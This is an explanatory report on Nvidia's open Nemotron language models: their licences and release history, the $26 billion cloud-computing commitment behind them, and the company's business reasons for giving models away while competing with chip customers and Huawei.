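# Nvidia's open AI models and competition with its own chip customers

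## What does Nvidia sell, and what are open models?

Nvidia sells most of the chips on which other companies train and run AI models. It also develops its own models, including the Nemotron language models, which anyone may download and use for free. Some of the heaviest users of Nvidia's chips, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are AI labs, companies that train leading models, so Nvidia now gives away the kind of product these customers build. In March 2026, Nvidia executives confirmed large spending on this work, which the press put at $26 billion. By December 2026, the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download open models.

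Nvidia still gets nearly all of its revenue from data-centre hardware. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that these were the first quarterly results since co-founder Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company in the interim.

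### From the chip to the data centre

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed sequence of arithmetic that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost all of that arithmetic is the multiplication of large grids of numbers. A chip can compute each cell of the result independently, so the work suits a graphics processing unit (GPU), which has thousands of small arithmetic units working at the same time. A conventional processor (CPU) has far fewer units, though they are more versatile. Nvidia introduced its first GPU in 1999 for video games, which involve computing the colours of many pixels at once. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition, and AI research moved to GPUs soon after.

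Training finds good values for the parameters. The GPUs run a batch of text through the model and compare each predicted token with the actual next token. They then calculate which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, make those changes, and go on to the next batch. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes runs of up to 25 trillion tokens. This long first stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further so that it follows instructions, uses software tools or handles a particular company's material.

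Inference means running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change, to get answers. In the simplest case the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again for the next, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs. Moving data often limits speed more than arithmetic does. According to the white paper, when a Nemotron-type model serves only a few users and has to respond quickly, the chip spends far longer fetching parameters from memory than computing with them. When thousands of tokens are in progress at once, traffic between chips becomes the main constraint.

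Chips have to exchange data because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of Nvidia's current language models, has about 560 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.1 terabytes, while an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A single copy of the model must therefore be split across more than a dozen H100s. (Nvidia also publishes a 4-bit version that needs roughly a quarter of the space.) This is why buyers of AI hardware need fast connections about as much as fast chips, and Nvidia sells both.

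Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020 and began to design its own data-centre CPUs. The first, Grace, appeared in 2023. The Blackwell generation, from 2024, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one liquid-cooled system. Its successor, Vera Rubin, began shipping in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Nvidia sells these systems as complete racks or as parts for others to assemble, and customers can link racks so that hundreds of thousands of GPUs work as one computer. The company owns no chip factories. TSMC and Samsung make its chips, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the systems.

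Nvidia also makes software, including CUDA, a programming platform launched in 2006 that lets developers use its GPUs for general computation as well as graphics. Hundreds of libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines for common jobs, are built on CUDA. Many AI developers never write CUDA code and instead work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's routines when the program runs on an Nvidia chip. According to Nvidia's *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2026, more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and its other tools, and more than half of the company's engineers work on software. The chapter also lists AI models and training data, along with the libraries, as components of Nvidia's data-centre platform. Nvidia's published revenue breakdown has no separate line for models.

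### Who the customers are

That breakdown divides data-centre customers into two groups. Nvidia defines "Hyperscale" as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, which in practice means Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and a few others. All other buyers fall under "AI Clouds, Industrial, and Enterprise". In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue and the other group for $47.5 billion, or 44%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

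Kress described the smaller group on an earnings call in August 2026, as reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...* (Estrada, 2026). It includes "neoclouds", which are smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out AI computing, as well as ordinary enterprises with their own machines and "sovereign" programmes, in which governments want AI capacity under national control. Some of these buyers run data centres with no connection to outside networks. They cannot send questions to a model on somebody else's servers, so a model they can download is useful to them.

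Neither group isolates the AI labs. Google and Meta are both hyperscalers and labs. Nvidia's direct customers are also a poor guide to who uses its chips. The *Segment Information* note in Nvidia's accounts lists AI model makers among those customers, along with clouds, distributors and server manufacturers. But labs also rent time on hardware that cloud companies own. Server manufacturers can also come between Nvidia and the user. Nvidia estimated that about 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

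Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, is an example. In November 2025 it committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic (2025) announced that the commitment would initially cover up to one gigawatt of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems (the industry measures large data centres by the electric power they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). Anthropic pays Microsoft, which obtains the systems, so Anthropic's demand reaches Nvidia as a sale to Microsoft. Engineers at Anthropic and Nvidia still work together directly, adapting Claude to Nvidia's hardware and Nvidia's future designs to Anthropic's workloads. In its November 2026 results, which TechPowerUp reprinted in *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), Nvidia still referred to more capacity for Anthropic "through cloud providers".

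### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Claude is a closed model. Users send text to servers run by Anthropic or a licensed cloud company, and get text back. Anthropic keeps the parameters, sets the price, and can change or withdraw the model.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters as files. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model anywhere and post-train it for more specialised uses. No one can take back copies that have already been downloaded. The files contain billions of numbers but no readable record of the training text, so a bank or hospital cannot tell from them whether the model learned from copyrighted or unsuitable material.

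Some developers also publish the training data and the recipes, meaning the code and settings for each training stage. Outsiders can then inspect both and, if they can pay for the computing, repeat or change the training. The licence separately determines what a user may lawfully do, so a company can publish a model's weights but forbid commercial use of them.

Nemotron falls between open-weight and fully open. In the white paper, Nvidia promised to release the weights, training software, recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", which excludes data it has no right to share. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page last updated in August 2026, gives a fairly candid account of the result. The recipes and code are open source. Most of the post-training material is effectively open source too, since around 50 datasets carry a licence that lets anyone reuse them with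 attribution.

Users must, however, apply for access to the main pretraining datasets, may use them only to train their own systems, and may not pass them on. Nvidia can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, after which the user has 14 days to delete every copy. These terms allow much more scrutiny than releasing only the weights would, but they are far more restrictive than "open data" usually implies. Nvidia describes the models as "truly open source" on a product page, but advises against the phrase on the reference page because the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, has approved neither of the two main Nemotron licences.

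The licence depends on the model. Nemotron 3 Ultra and the newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning use OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive Linux Foundation licence that allows commercial use and places no restrictions on the model's outputs. The smaller Nemotron 3 Nano and Super remain under the Nvidia Nemotron Open Model License, which Nvidia (2025) drafted itself and which also permits commercial use. A few of the family's more specialised models are for non-commercial use only. The downloads of Nano, Super and Ultra contain no licence text, only a link to a web page, and the terms on that page could change without any change to the model files.

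A company can run Nemotron's weights in production without paying Nvidia for them. But to deploy Nemotron through NIM, Nvidia's ready-made inference software, it needs an Nvidia AI Enterprise licence, which has a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year.

### Nemotron from 2023 to 2025

The first Nemotron models appeared in November 2023, with 8 billion parameters and restricted access. In June 2024, Nvidia followed them with Nemotron-4 340B, a far larger model of its own design that developers mostly remember for generating artificial data to train other models. The 2023 models had "nemotron-3" in their file names but are unrelated to today's Nemotron 3, and the 2024 model is not part of the Nemotron 4 family that Nvidia announced in 2026.

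In September 2024 Nvidia switched to a cheaper approach, post-training Meta's open-weight Llama models to reason better. It published versions with 49, 70 and 253 billion parameters. For about a year, the main Nemotron models were improved versions of a chip customer's work. Nvidia returned to training from scratch in 2025, first with a research series in March and then in August with Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the first model of the new design that it offered as a product. Nvidia still builds on other companies' models in some cases. The current Nemotron safety filter is adapted from Google's Gemma, and some of the models that Nvidia uses to grade other models' answers derive from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

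Nvidia (2025) announced Nemotron 3 in three sizes on December 15, 2025, but only Nano was available that day. All three are "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide their parameters into many separate blocks and select a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number used for each token largely determines how much computing that token takes.

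| Size | Announced in December 2025 (total / active parameters) | As released (total / active parameters) | Release | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 30 billion / up to 3 billion | 31.6 billion / 3 billion | December 2025 | Routine tasks such as debugging and summaries |
| Super | about 100 billion / up to 10 billion | 123.6 billion / 12 billion | March 2026 | Many agents working on one problem |
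| Ultra | about 500 billion / up to 50 billion | 560.5 billion / 55 billion | June 2026 | Research and long-range planning |

The agents in the table are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, calling on tools or other models. In the announcement, Nvidia suggested that developers use Nemotron alongside closed models rather than replace them, sending the hardest steps to a leading proprietary model and the rest to Nemotron to lower the bill.

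Nvidia also publishes open models for uses other than language. On December 1, 2026, it announced new versions of several: GR00T 2 for robots, Alpamayo 2 Edge for self-driving machines and CodonFM 5B for biology.

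## What did Nvidia confirm in March 2026, and what does the $26 billion pay for?

In March 2026 the technology magazine WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years building open models. WIRED attributed the figure to a 2025 financial filing and wrote that Nvidia executives had confirmed the plan in interviews. Other outlets repeated the figure, sometimes citing the filing as their main source. The Decoder, for example, opened its article *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* by saying that a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, "reveals" the plan.

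In the filing, Nvidia described the $26 billion item as rented computing for research and for one of its cloud services, and did not mention open models there. The link between the money and open models comes from the executives.

### The entry in the filing

The document is almost certainly Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the report that the company had to file for the quarter ending on October 26, 2025. One of its notes covers commitments, meaning contracts that oblige Nvidia to pay for something later. Among them are $26 billion of multi-year cloud service agreements, under which Nvidia rents computing from cloud companies, often on chips that it sold to them. WIRED's amount, period and filing year all fit this entry. Nvidia expected to pay as follows:

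| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate calendar period | Payments due |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (last quarter only) | November 2025 to January 2026 | $1 billion |
| 2027 | February 2026 to January 2027 | $6 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $6 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $5 billion |
| 2030 | February 2029 to January 2030 | $4 billion |
| 2031 and later | February 2030 onwards | $4 billion |

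Half of the money is therefore due by January 2028. The last row has no end date, so "over five years" is a reasonable approximation.

Nvidia added that it expected to use the agreements "to support our research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's own AI computing service. Nvidia also warned that the cloud companies might reduce or end some of the capacity, or sell it to others, in which case Nvidia would owe less.

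Nvidia may pay less than $26 billion, because its bill shrinks if a cloud company finds another customer for some of the machines, though Nvidia still has to pay if it doesn't. For that part of the total, Nvidia has in effect guaranteed the cloud company some income, so the $26 billion doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia plans to use all the computing itself. Nvidia did not disclose how large that part is.

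The $26 billion is money that Nvidia had already agreed to pay. It is listed alongside other commitments: $50.3 billion for manufacturing and supplies, $6.5 billion for investments (mostly a planned stake in the chipmaker Intel) and $2.1 billion for other things. It is not a budget for open models, which would also include the salaries of the people who build them and any computing that Nvidia had yet to order.

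Nvidia records a commitment to buy cloud services as an expense only as the cloud company delivers them. When Nvidia's researchers use the rented machines, the cost counts as research and development spending. Most of the $26 billion is therefore likely to be part of Nvidia's research spending in the coming years, so adding the two together would count the same money twice.

### How much of it could go to open models?

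Nvidia's research covers far more than language models. Chip designers simulate a processor in detail before a factory makes it, and software engineers need large systems to test their libraries on. Nvidia also trains open models for robots, vehicles and biology, so its executives may have meant more than Nemotron when they said "open models". In its chief financial officer's commentary on the same quarter, Nvidia again named research and DGX Cloud as the two purposes, and again gave no split between them.

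Some circumstantial evidence suggests that research accounts for much of the total. In August 2025, Nvidia reported that its total purchase commitments had risen from $43.5 billion to $45.8 billion in a quarter. It attributed the rise to additional cloud agreements for research and development and did not mention DGX Cloud. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for that quarter, which ended in July, shows that the computing and infrastructure part of research spending rose 68% from a year earlier, while pay and benefits rose 30%.

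DGX Cloud also became less prominent in the accounts. Nvidia named it as part of its main business segment in both 2025 reports, but left it out of the segment's description in the report for April 2026. The omission is weak evidence because Nvidia shortened the whole description and dropped several other products, including the GeForce NOW game-streaming service.

The timing also fits the executives' account. The cloud commitments doubled between late July and late October 2025. Nvidia released Nemotron Nano 9B v2 during those months and announced the much larger Nemotron 3 family soon afterwards. Preparing to train a model with more than 500 billion parameters would have increased Nvidia's need for computing, but so would expanding its chip, robotics and software research, which it was doing at the same time.

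By a rough estimate, pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra would cost about $17 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and the model has 55 billion active parameters. If Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens, the longest run described in the Nemotron 3 white paper, pretraining took about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that, so the run would need nearly 6 million GPU-hours.

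At the same price, the $6 billion due in fiscal 2027 would rent about 230,000 H100s for a year. The final pretraining run of Nvidia's largest language model would use about 0.3% of that computing time. Prices and hardware vary, so the estimate could be off by several times, but even a tenfold underestimate would put the run at only 3% of one year's payments.

The cost of pretraining the released models can't explain a commitment of this size, but final runs are only part of the cost of developing a model. Developers also pay for smaller experiments, failed runs, generating artificial training data and post-training, in which a model may attempt the same tasks many times. Nvidia may also be planning much larger models. All this could plausibly cost billions of dollars, but the public figures don't show whether open models account for most of the $26 billion or a modest share.

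### Computing outside the cloud agreements

The $26 billion also leaves out some of what Nvidia spends on research computing, such as equipment it buys for itself. Nvidia spent $4.8 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets in the nine months to October 2025, though that figure also covers other things, including laboratories and offices.

Nvidia also leases data centres. Unlike a cloud agreement, which provides working computers, a data-centre lease usually provides a building with power and cooling, where the tenant installs its own machines. In July 2025 Nvidia had signed $7.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, most of them for data centres. By April 2026 that figure had risen to $32.4 billion. The leases run for 3 to 20 years, and Nvidia described them as "primarily for data center leases to support our research and development efforts".

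By the spring of 2026, Nvidia had committed more money to future leases than the total WIRED had reported. The leases last longer, so the two totals are not directly comparable year by year. Still, the leases meant that the cloud agreements were no longer Nvidia's only large source of additional research computing, and perhaps not the largest.

The $26 billion is therefore an upper limit only on the cloud computing that Nvidia had contracted to rent, for all purposes, as of October 2025. Less than that goes to open models if DGX Cloud or other research uses any of it. Nvidia's total spending on open models could be lower or higher than $26 billion, because the figure excludes staff, leased data centres, Nvidia's own machines and acquisitions such as Hugging Face.

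In the April 2026 report, which it filed after WIRED's story, Nvidia still used the general phrase "research and development" for the leases. Elsewhere in the report, it described open-source models as a business risk, since demand for its products could fall if people run such models on competitors' hardware.

### A moving total

Nvidia's cloud commitment has changed since October 2025, after more than doubling in the previous three months. Nvidia's July 2025 report included cloud agreements in a $45.8 billion total without listing them separately. In November, its financial commentary put the agreements at $26.0 billion, "up from $12.6 billion sequentially", meaning since the previous quarter. This $26 billion is the total that WIRED presented in March 2026 as a five-year plan.

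The agreements then grew more slowly. They totaled $27 billion at the end of January 2026 and, according to GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, $29 billion in July.

These totals count only what Nvidia still has to pay. Payments reduce them and new contracts increase them, so a total can stay nearly flat even when Nvidia signs a fair amount of new business. Under the October 2025 schedule, Nvidia was due to pay $1 billion by the end of January 2026 and about half of the next year's $6 billion by the end of July. If it paid on time and the cloud companies resold none of the capacity, it must have signed about $7 billion of new agreements over those nine months for the total to reach $29 billion.

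Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew much faster. According to Jon Peddie Research, chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors in August 2026 that these had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory purchases. By November, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The $29 billion of cloud agreements is equal to about 5% of that total.

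Research spending is a more useful comparison. Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026. The $26 billion covers more than five years, so comparing all of it with one year's research spending would be misleading. The $6 billion due in fiscal 2027 equals about a third of the previous year's research spending. That spending has since grown to about $6.3 billion, or 7.7% of revenue, in the quarter to April 2026, which is roughly $25 billion a year. At that rate, the cloud payments due in fiscal 2027 come to about a quarter of the research budget, if all of them count as research.

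A quarter of the research budget is a larger share for rented computers than one would expect if Nvidia were only testing chips and software. Nvidia can easily afford it. In the three months to October 2026 alone, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, more than the entire $26 billion in WIRED's headline.

### The models since March 2026

Nvidia's model releases are separate evidence about the programme, though not about its cost. Nvidia completed the Nemotron 3 family with Ultra in June 2026 and released the first Nemotron 3.5 models in August. From December 2025 to August 2026, it released a significant new language model every two or three months. This was a real change of pace from the preceding period, much of which Nvidia had spent adapting Meta's Llama, and it is consistent with what the executives told WIRED.

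On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, the first model of the next generation. Nvidia plans to release it in early 2027, though some coverage gave the impression that developers could already use it. Until the release, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the 3.5 models are the newest that anyone can download.

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, shortly before that announcement. Five days later, Nvidia published its quarterly results with a statement from Kress, now interim chief executive as well as chief financial officer. She praised the start of Vera Rubin sales and assured investors that the company's "roadmap is on track", but did not mention open models. In August, she had discussed the computing behind Nvidia's work and presented the cloud agreements and data-centre leases together as sources of infrastructure.

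The announcement of Nemotron 4 Super, less than three weeks after Huang left, is a better sign that the work is continuing under Kress. Nvidia must have prepared most of it while Huang was still in charge, though, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent successor would do. A successor would inherit the cloud contracts, with payments running into the next decade, but could use the rented machines for something other than open models.

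## Why would a chipmaker give models away?

Nvidia charges nothing for Nemotron's weights, so any return on its investment has to come from elsewhere, mainly from selling more chips. Its executives say so openly. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, Catanzaro, a vice-president who helps lead the Nemotron project, called the work "a business decision" and said Nvidia wasn't doing it out of charity.

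Four reasons come up in interviews with Nvidia's executives and in its annual report. Cheap models may lead people to buy more computing. Companies that can't train a model may become customers once they can adapt a free one. Nvidia learns what its future hardware has to do by building models. And a steady supply of models that run well on Nvidia's chips gives it some protection if other developers tune their models to rival chips.

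### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky applied this to the computer industry in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He wrote that cheaper flights to Miami fill the city's hotels, so a hotel owner would like flights to cost as little as possible. The lowest price that can last is the "commodity price", reached when many competitors sell goods that buyers regard as interchangeable. Spolsky therefore advised companies to "commoditize" their complements by encouraging this kind of competition. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the strategy, suggests that he probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

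Microsoft is Spolsky's main example. When it licensed an operating system to IBM for the first PC, it kept the right to license the same system to others. Other manufacturers copied the PC, competition pushed down its price, and every cheap PC needed an operating system from Microsoft.

AI models are a complement to Nvidia's chips. A company that uses AI pays for computing and, if the model is closed, also for the model maker's research and profit. With an open-weight model, it pays only for the computing. In an invented example, a task costs $1 on a closed model, and 40 cents of that pays for computing. A company that spends $1,000 gets 1,000 tasks done, and $400 goes to computing. With a free model that needs the same computing per task, the $1,000 covers 2,500 tasks and all of it goes to computing.

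The gain depends on whether the company has 2,500 tasks worth doing. If it has only 1,000, it saves $600 and spends the same $400 on computing as before. If the free model is also more efficient and needs only 20 cents of computing per task, that spending falls to $200, and the company would have to run more than 2,000 tasks before chipmakers gained anything.

Investors have twice feared that spending would fall. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2025). Chip stocks fell again in July 2026 after another Chinese lab, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the leading models. Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 87 cents for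 DeepSeek's V4.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the market had misread both events. "Free AI should be great for hardware," he told Axios (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). He argued that cheaper models would bring AI to more people and businesses and so increase demand for chips.

So far Nvidia's sales haven't contradicted Huang. Nvidia reported record revenue a month after the DeepSeek shock, and its revenue for fiscal 2026, which began that January, rose 65% to $215.9 billion. In the quarter after Kimi K3's release, revenue grew another 20%. But the makers of closed models were expanding quickly over the same period, and their purchases alone would have pushed sales up. The totals show that cheap models didn't make sales collapse, but not how much those models contributed to the growth.

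Spolsky himself doubted that a hardware company could do this. Spolsky argues that software makers can easily turn hardware into a commodity, because a small layer of code lets the same program run on many machines. The reverse is "incredibly hard", since one piece of software rarely replaces another exactly. Spolsky's example was makers of video chips, a group that included Nvidia, which in 2002 mostly sold graphics chips for games. These companies didn't try to commoditise games because someone who wants to play *Halo* won't accept a different game in its place.

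Language models are easier to swap than games or office software because they all take in text and return text, but they aren't yet a commodity. In July 2026 Anthropic could still charge more than three times as much for Fable 5 as Kimi K3 cost, so some buyers evidently thought it was worth the extra money. The Decoder had reported in March that Western companies mostly chose closed models, even though free Chinese ones were widely available. If buyers want the best model rather than a cheap one, a free model that isn't as good will lower prices only for easier work.

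Keeping up is also expensive. Meta had a similar strategy for its Llama models but has since become less committed to open releases. In his newsletter *Interconnects*, Nathan Lambert argues that "very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models", and that Meta's reason was hard to act on for long. But when he interviewed Catanzaro, Lambert described a company like Nvidia as the only kind with an obvious business model for open models, because it profits when researchers do their work on its chips. Meta sells advertising, so cheaper models help it much less directly.

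### Customers who cannot train their own models

Few companies can afford to pretrain a large model, but many more can post-train a finished one on their own data and run it, which requires buying or renting computing power. Open models could therefore bring Nvidia customers it would not otherwise have.

Nvidia is particularly interested in such customers because a few AI labs and cloud companies account for much of its demand, and some of them are designing their own chips. *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (박, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on reporting by the American site The Information, gives this as a reason for Nvidia's investment in its next models. Companies and start-ups that can't build a model can adapt an open one to their own services, and they then need a lot of computing power to train and run it.

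*Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs* (Kantrowitz, 2025) describes how giving models away would make Nvidia money. A company that gets an open model working well, even one that never deals with Nvidia directly, may run larger workloads on Amazon's or Oracle's cloud, and the cloud company then needs more of Nvidia's hardware.

Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice-president for generative AI software, said in Stack Overflow's *Even the chip makers are making LLMs* (2026) that the software company ServiceNow had used Nvidia's data to build its own model, Apriel. ServiceNow then published some of its training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model can practise on. Briski didn't say how much computing ServiceNow bought as a result, or whose chips it used.

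Nvidia has done something like this before. In the Interconnects interview, Catanzaro recalled being a graduate student at Berkeley in 2006 when Nvidia's chief scientist visited and encouraged people to try CUDA. Catanzaro rewrote part of a machine-learning program in about 15 minutes, and it ran roughly 200 times faster than his code for a conventional processor. Academics using Nvidia's tools also created the image-recognition network AlexNet. Catanzaro wants Nemotron to help future students in the same way.

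One weakness of the comparison is that a program written in CUDA needs Nvidia's chips, while a company can download Nemotron and run it on a competitor's. Catanzaro conceded that growth in AI is "not automatic" growth for Nvidia.

A new user of an open model does not always add to demand for Nvidia's chips. If a bank switches from a closed model to Nemotron and both run on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia may sell no more hardware. Nvidia gains if the closed model ran on another company's chips, or if the bank would otherwise have done less with AI. Even if total sales stay the same, Nvidia may benefit from having more buyers, because each one has less bargaining power.

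Nvidia's revenue from data-centre customers other than hyperscalers rose 195% in the year to October 2026, while revenue from hyperscalers rose about 70%, according to figures from secwatch.observer. Faster growth among smaller customers is what one would expect if open models were widening the market. But these customers include neoclouds that rent Nvidia's hardware to AI labs, so some of the apparent newcomers are the same labs renting from a different provider.

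### Building models to design better hardware

Catanzaro considers hardware design the most important reason for Nemotron. He said the models' purpose was to let Nvidia "continue to exist as a company".

Nvidia's chips are fast because they are specialised. The company's engineers choose a few kinds of computation to speed up and leave the rest to conventional processors. They must choose well before the chips go on sale, while AI researchers keep changing how models work. For instance, the spread of mixture-of-experts models made the network between chips more important, because the blocks of such a model often run on different chips.

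Catanzaro said that Nvidia can learn only some of what its customers need by asking them. Labs such as Meta try to help, but the facts that matter most for chip design come from expensive experiments whose results the labs keep private, so Nvidia runs its own experiments.

Many of the numbers in a neural network are zero or close to it, and a chip can save time by skipping them, a technique known as sparsity. Nvidia has built circuits for this into its GPUs since the Ampere generation in 2020. Catanzaro doesn't think people use them enough, and said Nvidia was still working out how to use them. If Nvidia had trained more large models of its own earlier, it might have learned sooner whether the circuits were worth including.

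Briski told Stack Overflow that while the chip designers are planning a new generation, engineers from the model teams tell them about recurring problems and suggest features that might help. The two groups talk daily, so the advice arrives before the plans are final. Briski's example was a system for storing context, the text and intermediate results that a model needs during a long task. Nvidia's models can handle contexts of a million tokens, which is too much to keep in the fastest memory all the time, and in January 2026 Nvidia announced hardware to store them. Training the models also tests complete data centres. Briski told WIRED that Nvidia builds models "to stretch our systems", including their storage and networking.

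Nvidia's chip plans also influence its models. According to the newsletter ByteByteGo, which interviewed Catanzaro later in 2026, Nvidia trained its larger models in a 4-bit number format because it knew its Blackwell chips would have fast circuits for that format. The training helped prove the new circuits useful, but the model team was following the chip plan rather than shaping it. Nvidia hasn't published a list of hardware decisions that its models changed, so outsiders largely have to take its word for the size of the benefit.

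Even if the benefit is large, it gives Nvidia a reason to build models but not to publish them. Google, for example, designs AI chips and trains its Gemini models side by side but keeps Gemini closed. Nvidia also has other sources of information, such as the Anthropic engineers who work with it on future chip designs.

Catanzaro argues, according to ByteByteGo, that developers can easily fool themselves about a model that nobody else uses. Outside users find faults that standard tests miss, and they try things that Nvidia's staff wouldn't think of. The argument is plausible, and such feedback matters more to Nvidia than to OpenAI or Google because Nvidia has no service comparable to their chatbots, which bring in a constant stream of real requests. But Nvidia could get some of the same feedback by lending a private model to selected partners, so the argument gives it a reason to release a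 model but doesn't show that it needs to.

### Models tuned to rival chips

Nvidia wanted to show that language models run well on its hardware even before it made Nemotron. In 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, some companies suggested that nobody could train such models on Nvidia's chips. Catanzaro said that Nvidia started Megatron, its software for training very large models, partly to prove them wrong.

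Nvidia is now concerned about free models that suit other companies' chips better. In the *Management's Discussion and Analysis* chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2026, it warns investors that good open models are making advanced AI widely available, and that if developers deploy them on competitors' platforms, this "could reduce demand for our products and services".

A free model is a complement to whatever chips it runs on, so it helps to sell them. If its developers choose a design that suits one company's chips and write fast routines for them, users get more from each dollar they spend on those chips. More users then buy them, and more programmers learn to write for them.

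Huang feared that this would happen with DeepSeek and Huawei, the Chinese technology company that makes Ascend AI chips. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’* reported his reasoning that Chinese technology would spread around the world along with AI. Patel was sceptical, and in *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026) he asks why a model that can run on any chip now would stop doing so. Huang replied that it might still run on other chips but would run best on Huawei's.

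This fits what Huang told Axios three months later, when he defended Chinese open models. He welcomed free models from anyone, provided they ran well on Nvidia's chips.

About a week after the podcast, DeepSeek released a preview of V4. DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia in the past but worked closely with Huawei on this model, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026). Huawei said it had adapted its entire line of large Ascend systems for V4 inference, the South China Morning Post reported. Other Chinese chipmakers also had V4 working on release day. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, only Nvidia had managed this with earlier models, and its competitors had usually needed months.

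Part of what Huang feared soon happened. Cygnus (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*, reported that large Chinese technology companies hurried to order Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR. A popular free model had raised demand for a competitor's hardware, which is the mechanism the annual report describes.

Huawei couldn't meet all of this demand. DeepSeek expected V4's throughput to be limited until Huawei shipped its newer systems in large numbers in the second half of the year, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as the year before, but factory capacity remained the main bottleneck. Analysts cited by TrendForce placed the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, both older than Blackwell. The 950PR is mainly an inference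 chip, and Huawei planned to follow it with a version for training at the end of 2026.

Huawei has found it harder to win training work. Before V4, DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips because the hardware was unstable and the software immature, The Decoder wrote. Which chips DeepSeek used to train V4 is in dispute. Some reports alleged that it used thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips; Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie. Another Chinese lab, Zhipu, says it trained an image generator entirely on Huawei's chips, so training on them is possible for at least some models.

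V4 did little visible damage to Nvidia's sales in 2026, partly because Nvidia had few sales left to lose in China. American export rules had already reduced them, and the Chinese government was discouraging companies from depending on Nvidia again. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Its sales elsewhere kept growing quickly after V4 appeared. Huang was worried mostly about these other countries, but a shift away from Nvidia there would take longer to show. Huawei was also short of chips even for customers in China, so the 2026 sales are weak evidence of whether he was right to worry.

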